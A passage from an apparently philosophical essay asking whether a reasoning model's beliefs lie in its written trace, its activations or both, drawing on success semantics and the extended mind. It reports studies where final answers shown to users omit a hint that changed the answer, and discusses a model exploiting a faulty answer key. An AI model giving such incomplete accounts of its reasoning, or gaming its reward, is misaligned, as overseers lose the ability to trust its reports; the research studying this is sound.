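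In this experiment, the trace was a better guide than the later explanation because it contained the reason for the omission. Young found a similar difference with a rough keyword search. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint that had changed the answer, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. Anyone who wants to know what a model believed should therefore read the original trace, if possible, rather than a summary or later explanation.

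Activations might eventually provide a check on the text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a classifier that detects unfaithful traces from a model's internal states with a balanced accuracy of about 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### From a trace to a belief

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. A bad argument is a reason to distrust an answer, but the model may not have used the argument it gives, even when that argument is good. Similarly, the text suggests what a model may believe, but what we can conclude from it depends on the other evidence available.

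| Evidence | What a reader can conclude about the stated beliefs |
|---|---|
| The trace omits something that influenced the answer | They may have contributed, but they were not the only cause |
| The model gives the same answer without the trace | This answer did not require the model to write them down, though it may still hold them |
| The forced answer stops changing partway through | Doubts after that point are not evidence of indecision, but the earlier steps may be accurate |
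| Changing a stated fact changes the answer to match | The statement guided this answer, and its ordinary meaning fits |
| Changing a stated fact changes the answer in a way its ordinary meaning does not predict | The text has an effect, but the reader should not rely on its ordinary meaning |
| The model acts on the same fact in several different tasks | It probably believes the fact, whether the text or the activations carry the belief |

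The last kind of evidence is often the easiest to collect, because it requires no access to the model's internals. Suppose a model writes that each multiple of 25 adds a second factor of 5. We can then ask it, in a new conversation, how many zeros there are at the end of the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. A model that believes what it wrote should answer 12. If it answers 10, it has counted the multiples of 5 but missed the extra factors in 25 and 50.

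## Which candidate passes the success test?

A model that answers 12 when asked about the numbers up to 50 probably has a belief about the multiples of 25, but we can't tell from the answer what carries that belief. It could be the text, the activations, or both together. It could also be neither, because the model has no beliefs or because a belief doesn't need any particular part of the model to carry it. No published work appears to have used Whyte's principle to choose between these four candidates, so any verdict is an inference from the theory.

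Related work supports different candidates. Shojaeenejad (2017), a master's thesis on success semantics, gives a neural state as an example of something that could be a belief, which suggests that the activations could carry the belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the best candidate for a belief in some AI agents is a written sentence.

### An answer with two sources

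Suppose a model's answer follows its trace with probability w. Otherwise, it follows an internal state, a pattern of activations that favours some answer regardless of the trace. The trace is right 80% of the time and the internal state 60% of the time, independently. The answer is right whenever the source it follows is right.

| Trace | Internal state | How often | Right answers | If w = 0.9 | If w = 0.1 |
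|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 32% | w | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong | Right | 12% | 1 − w | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | | 100% | 0.6 + 0.2w | 78% | 62% |

The chance of success is w + 0.6(1 − w) if the trace is right and 0.6(1 − w) if it is wrong, so the trace makes a difference of w. The chance is 0.8w + (1 − w) if the internal state is right and 0.8w if it is wrong, so the internal state makes a difference of 1 − w.

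When w is 0.9, a correct trace raises the chance of success from 6% to 96%, while a correct internal state raises it only from 72% to 82%. When w is 0.1, a correct trace raises it from 54% to 64%, and a correct internal state raises it from 8% to 98%.

The answer depends on which version of success semantics we use. Nanay requires only that a correct representation make success more likely, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Both sources pass that test whenever w is between 0 and 1, since a correct trace adds w to the chance of success whether the internal state is right or wrong, and a correct internal state likewise adds 1 − w. (Nanay meant his formula for states that guide bodily movement, so applying it here stretches it.) Whyte requires a guarantee of success, which neither source provides unless the other is also right. Even when w is 0.9, a correct trace still leaves a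 4% chance of failure.

This is the many-beliefs problem again, and in one way it is worse here than in the pub example. The woman gets her cider only if all her beliefs about the pub are true, but the model can succeed when one of its sources is wrong. When w is 0.9, it answers correctly 78% of the time, although both sources are right only 48% of the time. Both sources being right is therefore sufficient for success but not necessary, and Ramsey asked for a condition that was both.

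The standard reply to the many-beliefs problem is to look at more actions. A researcher could delete the trace and ask the question again, so that the model has only its internal state to act on, or give the trace to another model that has no belief of its own about the answer. But both are interventions by the researcher, and González de Prado Salas would object that the theorist has then chosen the actions that determine the belief's content.

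Two other replies seem more promising. The first is that the trace and the activations may have the same content. If both represent that there are four multiples of 25, they are true or false together, and the model has one belief with two bearers. The example rules this out by making the two independent, but they may often agree in practice.

Second, w may be an average over many runs. In any single run, the answer may follow only one source, and the truth of that source is then enough for success. Zhao, Sun and colleagues made a model follow a written error by changing its activations at that step. If something like this determines which source the answer follows in each run, the bearer of the belief differs from run to run, and w is only how often the bearer is the text. But if the answer depends on a random draw between the sources at the last moment, there is no fact about which one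 is the bearer until the draw has happened.

### Why the bearer may change

The value of w is likely to differ between tasks, and training can change it. Let t be how often the trace is right and s how often the internal state is right. The expected reward is

J = wt + (1 − w)s

so a small increase in w changes J at the rate t − s. In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the reward favours relying more on the text. If training raised the internal state's accuracy to 90%, the rate would be −0.1, and the reward would favour relying on the text less. This may be what happened to the models that learned to score pictures without needing their own written assessments.

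The value of w also affects how each source improves. Other things being equal, the pressure towards right traces is proportional to w, because a right trace raises the chance of a reward by w. The pressure towards a right internal state is proportional to 1 − w. The source that the answer already follows therefore gets more pressure to improve, and it becomes more worth following as it improves. So two models could start with similar abilities and end up relying on different sources. This could partly explain why a few good solutions at the start made such a difference in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, although they did not measure w.

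A belief can be in the text on one task and in the activations on another, much as a person might memorize one phone number and keep another on paper.

### The case for text and the case for activations

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for text using agents in a simulated town called Smallville. A program records each agent's observations and plans as sentences in a "memory stream", chooses the important ones, and gives them to a language model that plans the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think having a sentence in the memory stream is the best candidate for having a belief, because an agent with that sentence is disposed to speak, plan and act accordingly.

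A reasoning trace has a weaker claim than this, since no program selects its sentences and makes them part of a plan. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that later computation may ignore the trace. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, contrast this with a person working through a proof on paper, where each line is a key input to the next. In a reasoning model, every token goes into the next step but may make no difference there. The case for text is therefore strong only on tasks where w is high.

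The simplest argument for activations, that text can affect the answer only through them, doesn't show that they carry the belief. The woman's belief that the pub is open can move her legs only through signals in her nerves, but those signals don't carry the belief, since the same signals would take her for a walk in the park. A belief must be able to combine with different desires, so the candidate must be a specific pattern of activations with several uses, not just whatever comes last before the answer.

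Millière and Buckner describe patterns like this in Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations for one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So one pattern guided many possible moves, as its content would lead us to expect. Later work suggests that the network uses a large collection of local rules, which sometimes conflict, rather than a single consistent picture of the board.

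Millière and Buckner also propose a way to check whether a mistake came from a false representation. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject, but the model gives it a plural verb. If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activations towards singular corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model made the mistake because it represented the subject wrongly. This is close to what success semantics needs, since it connects a particular failure with a particular false state. The same method should work for a false sentence in a trace.

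### The two together: Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a belief can be partly outside a person's head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

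Clark and Chalmers reject the claim that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, because every explanation of what he does would then need an extra belief about his notebook, which they consider "one step too many". A similar claim could be made about a model, that its activations represent only what its trace says.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has 51st Street in his notebook. He walks to 51st Street, so the twins have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs. A language model can briefly have a twin like this. Two runs with the same weights and the same text have the same activations. If random sampling then produces "24" in one run and "25" in the other, the runs differ only in that written number until the network processes it. When w is high, they will probably give different answers.

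Clark and Chalmers name four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- Its information is easy to get at.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there.

A trace easily meets the access condition, because the network can use every token in it when producing the answer. The consulting and endorsing conditions are harder to meet. A model with w at 0.1 processes its whole trace before each answer, but nine out of ten answers do not follow it. Clark and Chalmers say that if they often acted without consulting a file, its contents would count less clearly as part of their beliefs. By that standard, a trace belongs to the model's beliefs by degree, and w is a natural measure of that degree.

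Clark and Chalmers are less sure that a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past. A model did write its own trace, but it is unclear whether it consciously endorsed anything. If an experimenter inserts a sentence, the model didn't even write it. They ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in his notebook, and leave the question open. This matters here because many experiments on reasoning text insert sentences into it. These experiments show that a model will follow an inserted sentence, but if belief requires past endorsement, that sentence would not be one of the model's beliefs.

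*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) applied the same conditions to agents with a searchable memory outside the model. In a trip-planning task, the agents saved up to 17 items but searched the memory only once per run and retrieved at most eight. In the basic version of this test, every fact they missed was in the memory. The agents could get this information almost instantly but seldom looked for it, so Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the memory did not meet the condition of endorsement. In another task, a program made the agent check the memory before every action. The agent repeated none of 12 actions when the memory was fast, but repeated 7.2 on average when a delay of 110 milliseconds left no time for a search.

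A reasoning trace is more like the memory in the trip task. The text is always there, but the network need not use it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) similarly describes a model that already "knows" the answer and ignores its external files as a closed system rather than an extended one.

Even a trace that the model always followed might not be part of its mind. Khan and Lipizzi discuss Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's objection that no degree of connection to a cognitive process can show that something is part of that process, since it might only feed information into it. A driver can follow every road sign without the signs being part of her mind. Khan and Lipizzi accept this and claim only that the memory plays the same functional role as working memory. Success semantics can't settle the dispute either, since it has no criterion for what may count as a belief.

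The philosopher Brie Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook is as much a part of his mind as his stored beliefs, but concludes that we should attach less importance to stored beliefs. In her view, only currently active states are mental in the full sense, and others are mental because they can become active or shape active thought. Applied to a language model, this view would favour the network's current activations over the text in its context.

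Otto's notebook may also be the wrong comparison, because he uses it for years and in many situations, whereas a trace may be used for only one answer. Clark and Chalmers's example of a person doing long multiplication with pen and paper fits better. They count the writing as part of the thinking, which is a weaker claim than saying it holds a belief. A line in a trace could likewise be part of how a model solves a problem without being something the model believes.

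If the bearer of the belief is a larger system, we need to specify which one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once the model has external storage or works with other agents. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests that we are talking to a "virtual" entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On this view, two entities that disagree could run on the same weights, and the text of a conversation would help determine which one we were talking to.

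In the example with w, success is guaranteed only when the text and activations are both true, which is a reason to treat them as one system. But in 44% of the cases in that example, one source is right and the other is wrong, and it isn't clear what the system then believes. If Otto's notebook said 53rd Street and he dimly remembered 51st, we would judge what he believed by where he went. For the model, we would again have to find out which source the answer follows.

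### Belief without a bearer

Perhaps we don't need to find what carries the belief. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. This is very close to Whyte's principle, but it doesn't mention an inner state. It also resembles Ramsey's account of the chicken.

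Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in extraverted ways, and nobody expects to find their extraversion in one part of the brain. Similarly, he says, a belief is a pattern of dispositions, whatever architecture produces it. He counts conscious experience as part of the pattern, so he proposes the term "belief*" for systems that have the other dispositions but may not be conscious.

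On this view, a model believes* that each multiple of 25 adds a second factor of 5 if it answers 12 for the numbers up to 50 and 24 for those up to 100, corrects someone who forgets the extra factors, and so on. Two models that do all this have the same belief*, even if one gets its answers from its text and the other from its activations. A critic could object that the models have different dispositions, because a false sentence in the trace would mislead only one of them. Schwitzgebel could reply that they differ only in how easily they can be misled, as two people with the same belief can. That seems reasonable for an occasional error, but a model that changed its answer whenever anyone altered a word in its trace would hardly have a stable pattern of dispositions.

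Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett reach a similar conclusion. They hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with those beliefs. By that standard, even a thermometer might have beliefs. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett responds that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. Chalmers says language models have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense.

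These views fit success semantics well, and they avoid most of the problems about what carries the belief. They are less useful to someone reading a trace. If a model usually counts the multiples of 25 correctly but gets one answer wrong, we can't tell from its general dispositions whether it wrote down a false number, ignored a true one, or made a mistake in its activations.

A more radical position is that reasoning models have no beliefs at all. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) hold that these models reason, but without mental states or representations in the philosophically demanding sense. In their view, the models learned a kind of behaviour by imitating people who think aloud and then refining the result. Success would then test the behaviour rather than any belief behind it. The Othello and grammar examples make it hard to deny every kind of representation.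 But a representation need not be a belief, and Millière and Buckner report the more cautious view that models' answers vary too much with the wording of a question to show stable beliefs. The inconsistent answers about the river and the salt flat are an example.

### Reasoning without words

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors and write no text until the answer. They are a useful test because they have no reasoning text to carry a belief. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods of this kind. In Coconut, the network's final activations at one step become its input at the next, in the place where a word would normally go. An intermediate result can then pass through all the layers again without being written down. The other method, CODI, trains a model to reach the right answer while matching its activations to those of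 a model that reasons in text.

Each model took six steps. When Li, Bai and colleagues replaced the vector at one step with zeros, several models' answers to school mathematics problems changed about 10% to 20% of the time, or more. Answers to common-sense questions mostly changed less than 10% of the time. The vectors therefore have some influence, but zeros carry no alternative content, so these changes may only show that zeroing a vector disrupted the model.

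They also stopped the models early to see when the right answer first became available. This usually happened within the first few steps on the common-sense questions, while later steps kept adding right answers on the mathematics problems. The measure counts a problem as solved from the first step that gives the right answer, even if the model later gives a wrong one, so the number of solved problems can't fall as steps are added.

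These models learned from worked examples, but a developer could also reward such a model for right answers alone. The reward could then shape the model's reasoning without selecting among sampled texts. If each vector is computed from the previous one without random choice, backpropagation can compute how a small change in an early vector would have affected the answer.

This would mean that success can test a belief that text doesn't carry. Text could still carry such a belief in other cases, just as Otto's notebook could still matter even though Inga uses her memory. In Coconut, a vector carries a result to the next step, as a written token does in other models. Carrying the result may be what matters, whether a vector or a token does it.

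Removing the text also leaves the many-beliefs problem in place. Li, Bai and colleagues found that a vector often influenced a later step directly, skipping the steps between, whereas in models that reasoned in text, influence mostly passed from one step to the next. An answer might come from the last vector, an earlier one, or something the network worked out from the question alone. Each source would have its own version of w, even though all are activations.

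### Whose success, and at what?

Three objections apply whichever candidate we choose. The first is that the success may belong to the developer. Whyte's principle concerns the fulfilment of the agent's own desires, and the developer wanted the right answers. Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's view that an agent has desires only if it uses goals in practical reasoning and has acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built from language models don't meet this standard, because their designers choose their goals.

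*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) suggests a way to define success without desires. As in Millikan's account of organisms, success would depend on the history that established the behaviour, which for a language model is its training. This gives a good account of success for the model, but it replaces Whyte's theory with a historical one. To keep Whyte's theory, one could say that the user's instruction gives the model a temporary goal. A model that uses the same information to give the right answer when asked for it, and to avoid that answer when asked for a wrong one, at least behaves as if its desires changed while its belief stayed the same.

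The objection may also matter less for content than it seems to. Suppose a dog learns to find truffles because its owner gives it a biscuit for each one. The dog wants biscuits and the owner wants truffles, but both get what they want only if the dog is right about where the truffles are. The dog's state therefore has the same success condition whether success means satisfying the dog or the owner. The conditions would differ if the owner also gave it biscuits for stones that smell of truffles.

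One objection is that a reward can be lucky or mistaken. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. A model can also work out the right answer but go unrewarded because the checking program can't read its format, which is Brandom's problem of the obstacle nobody thought of.

Isolated accidents like these are not very serious, because content depends on what explains success over many cases. Suppose an answer key has misprints in a random 2% of its answers. A model that always gives the true answer will be rewarded 98% of the time, and it can do better only by memorizing the misprints. But if the key comes from a program that omits the extra factors of 5, it will give 20 zeros for the numbers up to 100. A model that counts only the multiples of 5 will then get every reward, and its success will depend on what the program would output. Nothing in the reward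 identifies this as an error. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might give some artificial systems their functions, and this is probably the best reply available. On this view, the key is faulty because its makers meant it to record the number of zeros. But the content of the model's states would then depend partly on what other people intended.

The remaining objection is that producing the right string of characters may not determine any content about the world. A grader can accept "B" whatever "New World Order" means. *Are language models rational?* (2024) offers a partial answer. If a model has only learned to predict text, truth may not be the standard for its representations. Further training that rewards truthfulness can select internal states for what they contribute to true answers, which makes truth part of the standard for whether those states are correct.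 Outcome rewards could have the same effect when the answer key is accurate.

But the fact still coincides with the string in the answer key, so success on those questions alone can't show which of the two a state is about. As with R1's early answers, we could tell only if the model used the same state in other tasks, such as defining the term.
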